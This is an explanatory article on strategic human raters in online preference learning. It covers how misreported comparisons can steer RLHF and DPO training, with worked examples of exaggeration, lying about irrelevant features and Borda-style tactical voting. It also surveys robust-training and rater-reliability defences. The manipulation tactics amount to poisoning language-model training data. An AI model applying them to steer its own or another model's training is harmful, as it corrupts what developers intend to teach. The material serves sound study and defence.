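# Strategic human raters in online preference learning

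## How raters' comparisons train a model, and why a rater might lie

Online preference learning uses people's judgements of which of two outputs is better to train an AI model in repeated rounds. These people, called raters, may be crowd workers, hired specialists, or ordinary users whose app asks which of two replies they like more. Most of the theory behind the method assumes that raters report their real preferences with some random error. A strategic rater, however, knows that the model will change in response to the judgements, has an interest in how it changes or in what the platform gives in return, and picks the judgement that serves this interest, whether or not it matches their real opinion. Researchers call it a misreport when the judgement and the opinion differ.

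Research on strategic raters combines machine learning with the economics of voting, auctions and forecasting. Its central question is whether a system can learn from people who have a stake in what it learns.

### From one click to a changed model

For example, a developer might have a language model that answers questions about local politics write two answers to the prompt "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?" Answer A opens with cleaner air and faster buses, and answer B opens with the cost to people who drive to work. A rater reads both and clicks on the better one. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, then moves on to the next pair.

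Training on judgements of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, described it as leading AI companies' primary strategy for making language models more capable and aligning them with human values. They listed Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where developers had found raters.

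A click records which answer won and nothing about the margin. To recover the margin, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward, r, which is a number for how good the rater finds it, and ties the rater's choices to the difference between two rewards:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. With no gap, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. With a gap of 1, the rater has a 73% chance of picking the better answer, and with a gap of 2, the chance is 88%. Even an honest rater therefore picks the worse answer more than one time in four when the gap is 1, so nobody can identify a lie from a single click.

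Next comes the reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Training adjusts the network until the gaps between its numbers make the stored clicks as probable as possible. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it, the training minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−gap)) over all stored pairs, where the gap is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The developer then tunes the language model itself to write answers with a high reward, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the tuning reaches its optimum, the result has a simple form:

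new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Halpern and colleagues point out that with a light penalty, even a small gap between two rewards can shift a large share of what the model writes. Suppose, for example, that the starting model writes only answers A and B, equally often, and 55 of 100 raters click on A. The fitted gap between the two rewards is about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the tuned model writes A about 88% of the time. If ten of those 55 raters had clicked on B instead, it would write A about 12% of the time.

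Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO for short, rests on the fact that the formula above runs in both directions: if the rewards determine the tuned model's probabilities, the probabilities also determine the rewards. Write π for the chance that the tuned model gives an answer and π₀ for the starting model's chance. The reward of an answer is then β log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so drops out of the gap. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss for each stored pair that involves only the language model:

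loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function. Each update raises the chance of the chosen answer and lowers the chance of the rejected one, and it pushes harder the more wrongly the current model ranks the pair. If the model at present implies a 73% preference for A, a click on B moves it with a weight of 0.73 and a click on A with a weight of 0.27. A rater who clicks against the model's present leaning gets more movement per click, honest or not.

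In their standard versions, both routes pool all raters' clicks and fit a single reward to them. That is harmless if the raters share one standard and differ only through lapses in attention. If they want different things, the fit has to settle the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues explain that in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and rewards that can take any value, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. Borda counting is an eighteenth-century voting method, so training on comparisons works much like an election, and people who want a particular result sometimes vote tactically.

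### Fixed datasets and repeated rounds

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the offline setting, in which each rater judges a predetermined set of pairs and the developer trains on the resulting dataset. Even in this setting, raters have a motive to lie, because each wants a final model that does well by their own reward function. A rater with strong views on cars might click on every answer that favours drivers, including the badly written ones. But each rater acts only once, so there is no later round in which they could benefit from a good reputation or lose it.

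In the online setting, the model changes between rounds. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a loop that a platform might run every week. The current model writes pairs of answers, and every rater reports the probability that the first answer in each pair is better. The platform takes a weighted average of the raters' reports for each pair and trains the model on these averages using DPO. It then deploys the new model and learns from customers' experience which answer in each pair they actually preferred. It uses this information to adjust each rater's weight before the next round. According to Hao and Duan, current practice omits this adjustment and weights all raters equally.

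Repeated rounds change what a rater can gain by lying. A report in the first week alters the model that generates the second week's pairs, so it affects which answers all the other raters compare. The platform can also keep a record of each rater's accuracy. This lets it discount raters who turn out to be wrong, but it also gives raters a new reason to act strategically, since someone could build up a reputation on pairs that don't matter to them and use it to influence the pairs that do. And a rater who sees new outputs every week has a chance to find out whether last week's exaggeration worked. Hao and Duan say that online raters have more room to misport than raters who answer once. But their formal model covers only part of this, because each rater in it tries only to maximise the sum of their weights over all the rounds.

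Kleine Buening and colleagues dispute that assumption. They argue that raters care about what the final model does, and that a theory should account for this. The distinction recurs throughout the subject. A steering rater cares about how the trained model behaves, while a weight-seeking rater cares about the influence or pay the system gives them. The steering assumption seems right for someone with a political cause. The weight-seeking assumption is probably closer for a crowd worker whose access to next month's jobs depends on an accuracy rating.

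### Ratings as moves in a game

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a developer elicits feedback through a mechanism rather than passively observing it, and the people who give it may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interest reveal what the designer needs to know.

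When a platform averages ratings, a rater can sometimes bring the result closer to their own opinion by lying. Suppose five people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the platform publishes the average. Four have given 6, 6, 6 and 7, and the fifth thinks the answer deserves a 7. An honest 7 would make the average 6.4, while a 10 would make it exactly 7. The fifth rater's best report is therefore three points above their opinion, and it would not look irregular. Hao and Duan mention the same behaviour in rating systems for language models, where a user may give an extreme 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

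A rule is strategyproof if no single rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Averaging the ratings is not strategyproof. If the platform published the middle rating instead, it would publish a 6 whether the fifth rater gave a 7 or a 10, so that rater would gain nothing by exaggerating. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, gives the classic example involving money, the second-price auction. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the bidder at 6 wins and pays the second-highest bid, 4. If this bidder bid less than the item is worth to them, they could lose the auction but could not lower the price.

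Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the definition to trained models. A training method is strategyproof if each rater can expect at least as much reward from the final model by answering truthfully as by answering like someone with a different reward function. It is approximately strategyproof if lying can gain a rater at most a stated small amount.

The designer wants honest raters only as a means to a good model, and there are two common ways to measure how good a model is.

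Social welfare is the average reward that raters get from the trained model's behaviour. If three raters get rewards of 4, 4 and 1, welfare is 3. If the third rater lies and the rewards change to 1, 1 and 4, the liar gains three points and welfare falls to 2. Strategyproofness alone does not guarantee high welfare. A platform that obeys one fixed rater and ignores everyone else gives nobody a reason to lie, but the other raters may get low rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof training can, in the worst case, lose most of the achievable welfare.

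Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rater, chosen in hindsight. In Hao and Duan's loop, the loss is the squared error between the platform's weighted average and what customers turned out to prefer. If the platform's total loss over 100 rounds is 18 and the most accurate rater's is 12, the regret is 6, or 0.06 per round. Theorists study how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows like √T, the regret per round shrinks toward zero, but if it grows like T, the platform keeps doing worse than its best rater by about the same amount per round.

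These measures assume different reasons for disagreement. Welfare suits the question about charging drivers, where people want different things and each of them counts. Regret suits questions that have a correct answer. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a later version of their work, Hao and Duan (2026) use the example of whether a certain route is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 in the afternoon, which road sensors can settle after a delay. Matching the most accurate rater is a sensible aim there, but it would be odd for a question of values, where no rater is the accurate one.

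### Scoring an honest probability

Where an outcome does arrive, the platform can score the raters' reports against it, but a badly chosen score can reward lying. In an example from Hao and Duan, the platform gives a rater a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if the distance is more than 0.2 but at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater believes that the first answer will prove better with probability 0.6. An honest report of 0.6 earns a weight of 0.5 if the first answer does prove better and nothing otherwise, so the expected weight is 0.3. Overstating this confidence by reporting 0.8 or more doubles the expected weight to 0.6, because the rater then earns the full weight if the first answer proves better.

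A proper scoring rule removes this temptation: under such a rule, stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier score, which charges the rater the squared distance between the report and the outcome. Let p be the rater's belief, q the report, and let the outcome be 1 if the first answer proves better and 0 if it does not. The rater's expected penalty is

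p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q equals p. For the rater with a belief of 0.6, the average loss is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.28 for a report of 0.8, and 0.40 for a report of 1.

The argument is valid, but it requires two things that a platform may not have. The first is an outcome to score against. Road sensors provide one for traffic, and customers' later choices may provide one for some kinds of writing, but no event will ever settle whether an answer about charging drivers should open with air quality. The second is a rater who cares about the score. Hao and Duan's accuracy-based weights build on the quadratic score, and they may be enough to keep a weight-seeking rater honest. A steering rater who would accept a worse score to give the model the slant they want can still benefit from lying.

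## When a false comparison pays

A misreport pays when it leaves the rater with a model they like better than the one their honest answers would have produced. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this exact by holding every other rater's answers fixed and comparing two training runs:

gain = expected reward after misreporting − expected reward after answering honestly

Both rewards come from the rater's true reward function, and they are expectations because clicks are partly random. If the gain is positive, the misreport is profitable. One profitable misreport is enough to show that a method is not strategyproof, but not how often real raters can exploit the failure.

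In this definition, the rater chooses a reward function to imitate rather than choosing each click separately. They then click as someone with that function would, which includes occasionally clicking on the answer that scores lower under it. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not let raters reverse clicks afterwards, because that would make it harder to distinguish manipulating the model from correcting their own mistakes.

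### Two raters and two answers

The paper's simplest example has two raters, two possible answers and two features. The features are abstract in the paper, but suppose they are detail and humour. Answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no humour. One rater's reward is the amount of detail in the answer, and the other's is the amount of humour. In the paper's notation, the raters' parameters are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

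The training method is Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. It estimates a separate reward function for each rater and picks the answer with the highest total reward, using cautious estimates where data are limited. The example assumes unlimited data, so the caution has no effect. If both raters are honest, A totals 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B totals 0.75 + 0 = 0.75, so the method picks A and the detail rater gets 0.5.

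Now the detail rater clicks as though they disliked humour as much as they like detail, which changes their apparent parameters to (1, −1). Their apparent reward for A falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while their reward for B stays at 0.75. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks B. The detail rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the humour rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. Average reward drops from 0.5 to 0.375. (Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same misreport to defeat a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.)

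The detail rater told the truth about detail and lied about humour, which they don't care about. They could instead have exaggerated their taste for detail, but to make B win they would have had to claim a taste more than twice as strong as their real one. A false dislike of humour only has to be more than half as strong as their real taste for detail.

Limiting how strong a preference anyone can report does not always help. Suppose the method limited every rater's parameter vector to a length of 1, the length of the detail rater's true vector. Parameters of about (0.45, −0.89) meet that limit and still give B the higher total, 0.34 to 0.28.

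### One rater against ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. The construction in their proof also works with specific numbers.

Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, an eleventh cares only about humour, and nobody cares about bullet points. Each rater values their favourite feature at a strength of 1, but the method accepts reported strengths of up to 10. Answer A has 0.9999 of accuracy and nothing else. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 of humour and 0.99995 of bullet points. If all the raters are honest, A totals 9.999 and B totals 0.01, so the method picks A and the humour rater gets nothing.

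The humour rater then clicks as if they cared only about bullet points, with strength 10. B's apparent total becomes 9.9995, just above A's 9.999, so the method picks B. The humour rater gets 0.01, while each of the other ten raters drops from almost 1 to 0.

This result is an unusual worst case, in which the rater removes about ten points of other people's reward to gain a hundredth of a point. The lie works only because the method accepts a strength of 10 from one person while the other ten have strengths of 1. If strengths were limited to 1, the apparent total for B would be about 1, and the lie would fail. In the proof, the others' strengths shrink as their number grows, so the lone rater can always match their combined strength. The proposition therefore rules out any guarantee that welfare stays high, but it is poor evidence about typical losses.

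The mechanism behind it seems more likely to occur in practice. A feature that nobody cares about is convenient to lie about, because no honest rater's clicks counteract the lie.

### Exaggerating with clicks

Raters choose between answers rather than entering parameters, so under the Bradley–Terry model they can report a stronger preference only by clicking on the favoured answer more often.

Suppose a rater's true reward gap between answers A and B is 1. In 100 such comparisons, an honest rater clicks on A about 73 times. If they click on A 95 times instead, the inferred gap is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The rater has almost tripled their apparent preference by switching 22 clicks from B to A, the answer they really do prefer.

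A second rater has a gap of −1.5, so they prefer B and click on A about 18% of the time. The effect of the exaggeration depends on how the developer combines the two raters' feedback.

One approach estimates each rater's reward function from that rater's clicks and then averages the estimates. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods of this kind. If both raters are honest, the average gap is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, and B wins. If the rater who prefers A exaggerates, the average gap is (2.94 − 1.5)/2 = 0.72, and A wins.

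The standard approach pools all the clicks. When all raters are honest, A gets 45.7% of the clicks, which gives a fitted gap of −0.17. The exaggeration raises A's share to 56.6% and the gap to +0.27, so the winner again changes from B to A.

The two approaches differ in how much one rater can change the result. In the pool, a rater has one vote per comparison, so the most they can do is click on A every time, which would raise the pooled gap in this example from 0.27 to 0.37. With separate estimates, the inferred gap grows without limit as the clicks become more lopsided. It is 4.6 for a rater who clicks on A 99 times out of 100 and 6.9 for one who does so 999 times out of 1,000. For a rater who never clicks on B, there is no finite best estimate. Suppose nine raters each have a gap of −0.5 and a tenth clicks on A 99 times out of 100. If the developer averages separate estimates, the tenth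 rater outweighs the other nine, because 4.6 is more than 9 × 0.5. In a pool, the ten raters would click on A only 44% of the time, and B would win.

A developer can restore a limit on a strategic rater's influence by bounding the parameters. Both Kleine Buening and colleagues and Park and colleagues assume such a bound, mainly so that their estimation theory works. A loose bound still allows the rater a lot of influence, as the bullet-point example shows.

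### Why exaggeration always pays in a pool

The two-rater example had a close result, so a small change could flip the winner. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about pooled clicks. Their finished model chooses randomly between pairs of options, with probabilities that depend on the fitted reward gap. It gives every rater the same expected reward as a lottery that, for each question, draws a rater at random and follows that rater's click. The result requires the training questions to have the same mix as the questions the model later faces.

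In the lottery, a rater who supplies a share λ of the clicks on every question holds a share λ of the tickets. They can't affect what happens when another ticket is drawn. When one of their own is drawn, they want it to pick the answer they prefer, but honest clicks under the Bradley–Terry model sometimes pick the other one. Multiplying their true parameters by any factor above 1 therefore raises their expected reward, and a larger factor raises it further. So no report is best, and as the factor grows, the rater's behavior approaches clicking on the preferred answer every time.

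Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that the incentive disappears if raters already click on the answer they prefer every time. These raters can't exaggerate their preference any further, and their only other option, clicking on the answer they like less, would lose them reward. Pooled training is therefore strategyproof in this setup.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a lie. A careful person who reads both answers and always clicks on the better one produces the same data as a calculating person who exaggerates. Which description fits depends on what caused the other 27 clicks in 100. Removing them improves the data if they were lapses of attention, but if they came from a mild preference that sometimes tips the other way, removing them destroys the developer's only information about its strength, and a mild preference then counts as much as an intense one. The Bradley–Terry formula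 is the same in both cases, so the clicks alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Ranking a rival last

With three or more answers, a rater can also gain by lying about a pair that does not include their favourite, because Bradley–Terry training is linked to Borda counting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the learned rewards rank answers by Borda count, even when raters want different things and the training data doesn't record which rater made each comparison. The proof assumes unlimited data, unrestricted rewards, and that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random.

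Leaving aside a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the solution unique, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins against every other answer, so an answer that won more comparisons must end up with a higher reward. The fit uses the total number of wins, so a win against a very weak answer counts as much as a win against a close rival.

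Suppose 100 raters each compare all three pairs that can be made from answers A, B and C, and always click on the answer they prefer. Their true rankings are:

- 44 raters prefer A to B and B to C.
- 46 raters prefer B to A and A to C.
- 5 raters prefer C to A and A to B.
- 5 raters prefer C to B and B to A.

The table shows how many comparisons each answer wins if everyone is honest, if three of A's 44 supporters choose C over B, and if all of A's supporters choose C over B while all of B's supporters choose C over A.

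| Answer | Everyone honest | Three of A's supporters misreport | All supporters of A and B misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 139 | 139 | 93 |
| B | 141 | 138 | 97 |
| C | 20 | 23 | 110 |

With honest raters, B wins overall, and it beats A 51 to 49 and C 90 to 10 head to head. Three false clicks in comparisons that don't involve A are enough to put A first. B still beats both of the others head to head, but A now has more wins in total.

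In the last column, both camps try the same trick and C wins, although 90 of the 100 raters think it is the worst answer. Choosing C over B helps A's supporters only while C is far behind, so they need some idea of how everyone else is voting, unlike a rater who exaggerates in the Wojtowicz lottery.

The table leaves out how much each rater cares, so it can't show whether the three liars made things worse overall. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, students use a chatbot for advice on college admissions. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Borda counting gives their mild dislike as much weight per person as the low-income students' urgent need, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. If A's supporters had as much at stake as those low-income students, the three false clicks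 would raise average reward.

The result in the table seems to conflict with the finding that pooled training is strategyproof when raters always click on the answer they prefer. All 100 raters do so when honest, yet three of them gain by lying. The two results assume different uses of the trained model. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it to choose between two answers at a time, so a rater who lies about B and C gets worse choices whenever the model faces that pair. In the Borda example, the developer wants the single answer with the highest reward, so A's supporters don't care where C ranks as long as A comes first. Tuning a language model toward high-reward answers looks more like the second case, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is small.

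Siththaranjan and colleagues took the incentive to misreport from the existing literature on Borda voting and did not observe anyone misreporting. Their synthetic experiment checked that learned rewards closely follow the Borda count. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. A user who wants model A to overtake model B can vote for a third model whenever it is paired with B. But leaderboards hide the models' names until the user has voted, so the user must first work out which model wrote which answer. A rater who wants to change what a model says about driving charges has an easier task, because the rater can see which side each answer takes.

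### What limits the gain

One limit on a rater's ability to lie is which comparisons they see. The humour rater could pretend to care about bullet points only because some pairs differed in their bullet points. If both responses in every pair had the same number, the rater couldn't use clicks to lie about that feature. Similarly, A's supporters need to see pairs of B and C, and a crowd worker who judges 50 random pairs may see very few.

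In online training, these chances can also disappear between rounds. Once the model has almost stopped writing C, raters rarely get to rank C above B.

The Borda result becomes less exact outside the ideal case because, according to Halpern and colleagues, developers have only a small sample of comparisons, and the reward model has to generalise from them to prompts and answers that no one has judged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write any of an enormous number of related texts and changes as the data come in. A false comparison of one pair therefore shifts the rewards of many similar answers. This could spread a rater's influence to prompts they never saw, but it also makes the result hard to control. Someone who marks down a clear answer because it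 favours driving charges may also teach the model to write less clearly about other subjects.

The incentive to misreport also depends on the size of the pool. In the lottery of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a rater's gain is proportional to their share of the clicks. In a pool of 1,000 raters with equal shares, a rater whose true gap is 1 can raise the pooled share for A by 0.027 percentage points by never clicking on B. The gain is positive, as the proof requires, but it would hardly justify any effort or risk of losing paid work. The incentive is stronger for a rater who supplies a tenth of all the clicks in some specialist field, because their influence is a hundred times as large. It is also stronger when the vote is close and only the winner counts, as it was for the three supporters of A.

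The penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually called the reference model, also reduces the effect of strategic clicks, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a general guard against excessive drift. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave the penalty out of their worked examples.

The effect of an exaggerated comparison depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the exaggeration that moved the two raters' pooled gap from −0.17 to +0.27 raises the tuned model's chance of writing A from 15% to 93% when β is 0.1. The chance rises from 46% to 57% when β is 1, and from 49% to 51% when β is 5. The effect also depends on how often the reference model writes A. If it does so only 1% of the time and β is 1, the exaggeration raises the chance of A from 0.8% to 1.3%.

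A strong penalty reduces the effect of honest clicks as much as false ones, so the model learns less from every rater. Its protection against false clicks can also weaken over repeated rounds. Suppose β is 5, but each week the developer uses last week's model as the new reference, and the two raters keep clicking as before. After ten weeks, the model writes A 63% of the time if the first rater exaggerates and 41% of the time if they are honest. The gap has grown from about 2 percentage points to about 22.

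## Strategic, adversarial and careless raters told apart

Suppose nearly everyone who judged the two answers about driving charges chose A, and one rater chose B. The developer can't tell why from the click alone. The rater may want a model that takes the drivers' side, or may expect the platform to reward people who choose B. They may want to wreck the model, or they may have slipped or clicked without reading. They may also have had no view until they were asked. Researchers have built separate theories around these explanations, and each leads to a different response to the click.

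### Six explanations for one click

Steering raters care about the model's behaviour, while weight-seeking raters care about their influence or pay. Designers assume that both kinds choose whichever reports best serve their goal. They therefore use incentives, changing the training rule or the formula for weights and pay so that honesty is the rater's best choice.

Seeking more weight and trying to steer the model can lead the same rater to click differently. Suppose a rater prefers A, expects most others to click on B, and works for a platform that gives more weight to people who agree with the majority. The rater clicks on B if they want more weight and on A if they want to steer the model. In the second case, they also keep clicking on A-like answers in later pairs where they mildly prefer the alternative. False clicks made to get more weight therefore hide disagreement and look ordinary,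 so a developer who looks for unusual raters will mostly find people who steer or who honestly disagree.

The adversarial model makes no assumptions about the attacker's goals. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can inspect all N comparisons and change up to a fraction ε of them in any way, including the outputs' features and the raters' choices. The designer can't use a motive to predict these changes, and so looks for an estimation method whose estimates a small number of corrupted comparisons can't change much.

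Noise models attribute wrong labels to chance rather than to an attacker. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one line of work that assumes labels flip at a known rate. If the rate is 10% and the true chance of choosing A is 73.1%, A receives 0.9 × 73.1 + 0.1 × 26.9, or 68.5% of the clicks. The developer can reverse the calculation to recover the 73.1%.

A low-effort rater would have an opinion after reading both answers but doesn't want to read them. The designer assumes that reading takes effort, and that the rater will read only if what they earn by it outweighs that effort. The last possibility is a rater with no settled preference. This person's answers don't come from a stable reward function, so the click on B isn't a distorted report of one.

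| Rater | Aim | Formal assumption | Response to the click on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A model they like better | Clicks imitate the reward function that serves the rater best | Change the training rule so that lying doesn't pay |
| Weight-seeking | Influence or pay | Reports maximise total weight or payment | Change the formula for weights or pay |
| Adversarial | Unknown | Someone alters up to a share ε of the data arbitrarily | Use an estimator that a few labels can't move far |
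| Noisy | None | Labels flip at random at some rate | Keep the click and correct for the flip rate |
| Low-effort | To save time | Reading has a cost | Pay in a way that makes reading worthwhile |
| No settled preference | None | Answers to equivalent questions vary without a stable reward behind them | Discard the item or ask a better question |

The click may also be perfectly honest, since under the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes choose the answer they like less.

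### Training that tolerates false labels

Mandal and colleagues fit the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. They start from some reward parameters, drop the fraction ε of comparisons that are least likely under them, refit on the rest, and repeat until the fit stops improving. When the data contain few examples of some kinds of output, they also construct a confidence region around the fitted parameters and train a policy that does well under pessimistic values within it.

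The guarantee depends on this coverage. If the comparisons vary enough in every feature, the shortfall from the best policy grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or with the fourth root of ε. For ε = 1%, these factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, and each is multiplied by terms that increase with the number of features and the length of the task. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

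Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but allow each one a correction, δ. The probability of the observed click becomes σ(g + δ), where g is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The fit pays a penalty of λ|δ| for each correction, so most corrections stay at zero. The best correction has a closed form:

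δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0)

For the click on B, with A ahead by 1, g is −1. If λ is 0.5, the correction is 1. In practice, the correction caps the weight of each click's influence on the rewards at λ. The click on B therefore has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.73 in ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most proportional to (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, m the number of prompt–answer combinations and n the number of labels. The error vanishes if s grows more slowly than n. But the theorem uses a penalty of 1/n on the corrections, in an objective that averages the fit over n labels. A correction of size δ then adds δ/n to the objective and improves the fit by less than that, so every correction stays at zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. In effect, the theorem shows that ordinary training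 can tolerate a small number of bounded distortions. The evidence for the corrections comes from experiments, none of which included errors from a rater trying to influence the outcome. The method beat standard training on three simulated robots with several kinds of artificial error, and on dialogue and summarisation with a small language model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) build on this method in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*. They correct the original formula, in which the probabilities of the two possible clicks did not add up to 1, and extend the guarantee from the learned rewards to the trained model and from fixed datasets to online training. Their theorems, too, use penalties large enough to keep every correction at zero. In their experiment, the full method won 7.6% of comparisons against a GPT-4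 model, compared with 6.3% for plain DPO and 7.0% for a version with only the corruption correction.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, show how a developer can remove the K pairs whose labels could do the most damage if flipped, without guessing which labels are false. In a simplified class of models trained with DPO, a click on A and a click on B pull the model in opposite directions, with weights that add up to 1 whatever the model's current preference. Flipping a label therefore always shifts the total pull by 1. The damage that a flip can do depends only on β and on how much the two answers differ in their features, so the developer can compute it before training.

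Removing the pairs whose answers differ most may discard those most useful for training. Yang and colleagues bound the total error by adding the harm from removing K pairs to the harm from up to K flips among the remaining ones. The harm from removal can occur even if every rater was honest. Their general bound is never lower than the corresponding bound for leaving the data alone, so whether removal helps depends on the dataset. Yang and colleagues also note that their guarantees do not rank methods. In their experiments, removal helped most when the flips fell on the high-impact pairs.

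### Whether worst-case protection covers strategic raters

A worst-case method covers a steering rater's lies as long as the rater supplies no more than the tolerated share of labels. It also limits the incentive to lie. Suppose a method guarantees that the trained model stays within a KL divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions) of κ from the model that honest labels would have produced under ordinary training. This holds whether or not the rater lies, so the two outcomes are close. By a standard inequality, the rater can then gain at most 2√(κ/2) times the range of their reward from lying. With κ at 0.005, this is a tenth of the range, so the method is approximately strategyproof. Yang and colleagues prove a divergence bound of this type, although their constants may be too loose for it to be reassuring.

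Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their work from Mandal's and Bukharin's in both perspective and technique. One reason to agree is that Mandal's and Bukharin's methods aim to recover a single true reward. When raters want different things, a model can do well by that standard and still serve many of them badly.

The limit on the number of false labels is a more serious weakness when everyone is mildly strategic. Suppose all raters have a true gap of 1 between A and B. If they were honest, A would get 73 clicks in 100, but each rater exaggerates a little, so A gets 80 and nobody looks unusual. The developer correctly suspects that about 7% of the labels are false and applies trimmed maximum likelihood. This method removes the least probable labels, which are clicks on B, so B loses 7 of its 20 clicks. A's share of the remaining clicks rises to 86%, and the inferred gap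 rises from 1.39 to 1.82.

The other corrections also make the error worse in this example. Capping each click's pull at 0.5 and correcting for a supposed flip rate of 10% both raise the inferred gap to 1.95. All these methods are designed for false labels that shrink the gap, so they widen it, but exaggeration had already widened it. Trimming also distorts honest data. If everyone had told the truth, removing 7 of the 27 clicks on B would have raised the inferred gap from 1 to 1.29.

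Online guarantees have the same limit. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) cites an earlier proof that, in a standard class of online learning problems, regret must grow in proportion to the total corruption over all rounds. The loss per round still shrinks toward zero if only a few rounds contain false feedback, but it need not shrink if everyone exaggerates slightly in every round, because total corruption then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a learner which treats all feedback as ideal can have higher regret than necessary.

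### Estimating who is reliable

If several people judge each pair, a developer can also look for raters who tend to be right. Dawid and Skene published the classic model for this in 1979. It assumes that every comparison has a hidden true label and that each rater has a confusion matrix, whose entry C(t, k) is the chance that the rater reports label k when the true label is t. The share of comparisons with true label t is π(t). The model also assumes that, given the true label, raters make errors independently of one another.

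The developer knows neither the true labels nor the tables. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates both by alternating between them:

1. Start with a guess at the probability of each true label, such as the share of raters who voted for it.
2. Use these probabilities to fill in each rater's table. C(t, k) is the fraction of comparisons with truth t on which the rater reported k, where each comparison counts in proportion to the probability that its truth is t. Set π(t) to the average probability of t.
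3. Use the tables to recompute the probability of each true label. It is proportional to π(t) multiplied by C(t, k) for every rater who judged the pair, where k is what that rater reported.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

No pass lowers the probability of the observed reports, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben give the same answer on ten pairs, while Cleo agrees with them on four and disagrees on six. For simplicity, assume each rater has a single accuracy instead of a full table, and both labels are equally common. The vote shares give Ana and Ben's answer a probability of 1 on the four agreed pairs and 2/3 on the six disputed ones, which makes their estimated accuracy 0.8 and Cleo's 0.6. On a disputed pair, their answer is now about 11 times as likely as Cleo's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 against 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6), so its probability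 rises to 0.91. The next pass of EM puts the accuracies at 0.93 and 0.44, and the one after that at almost 1 and 0.40, so EM now gives Ana and Ben's answer a probability close to 1 on the disputed pairs, although only two of the three raters chose it.

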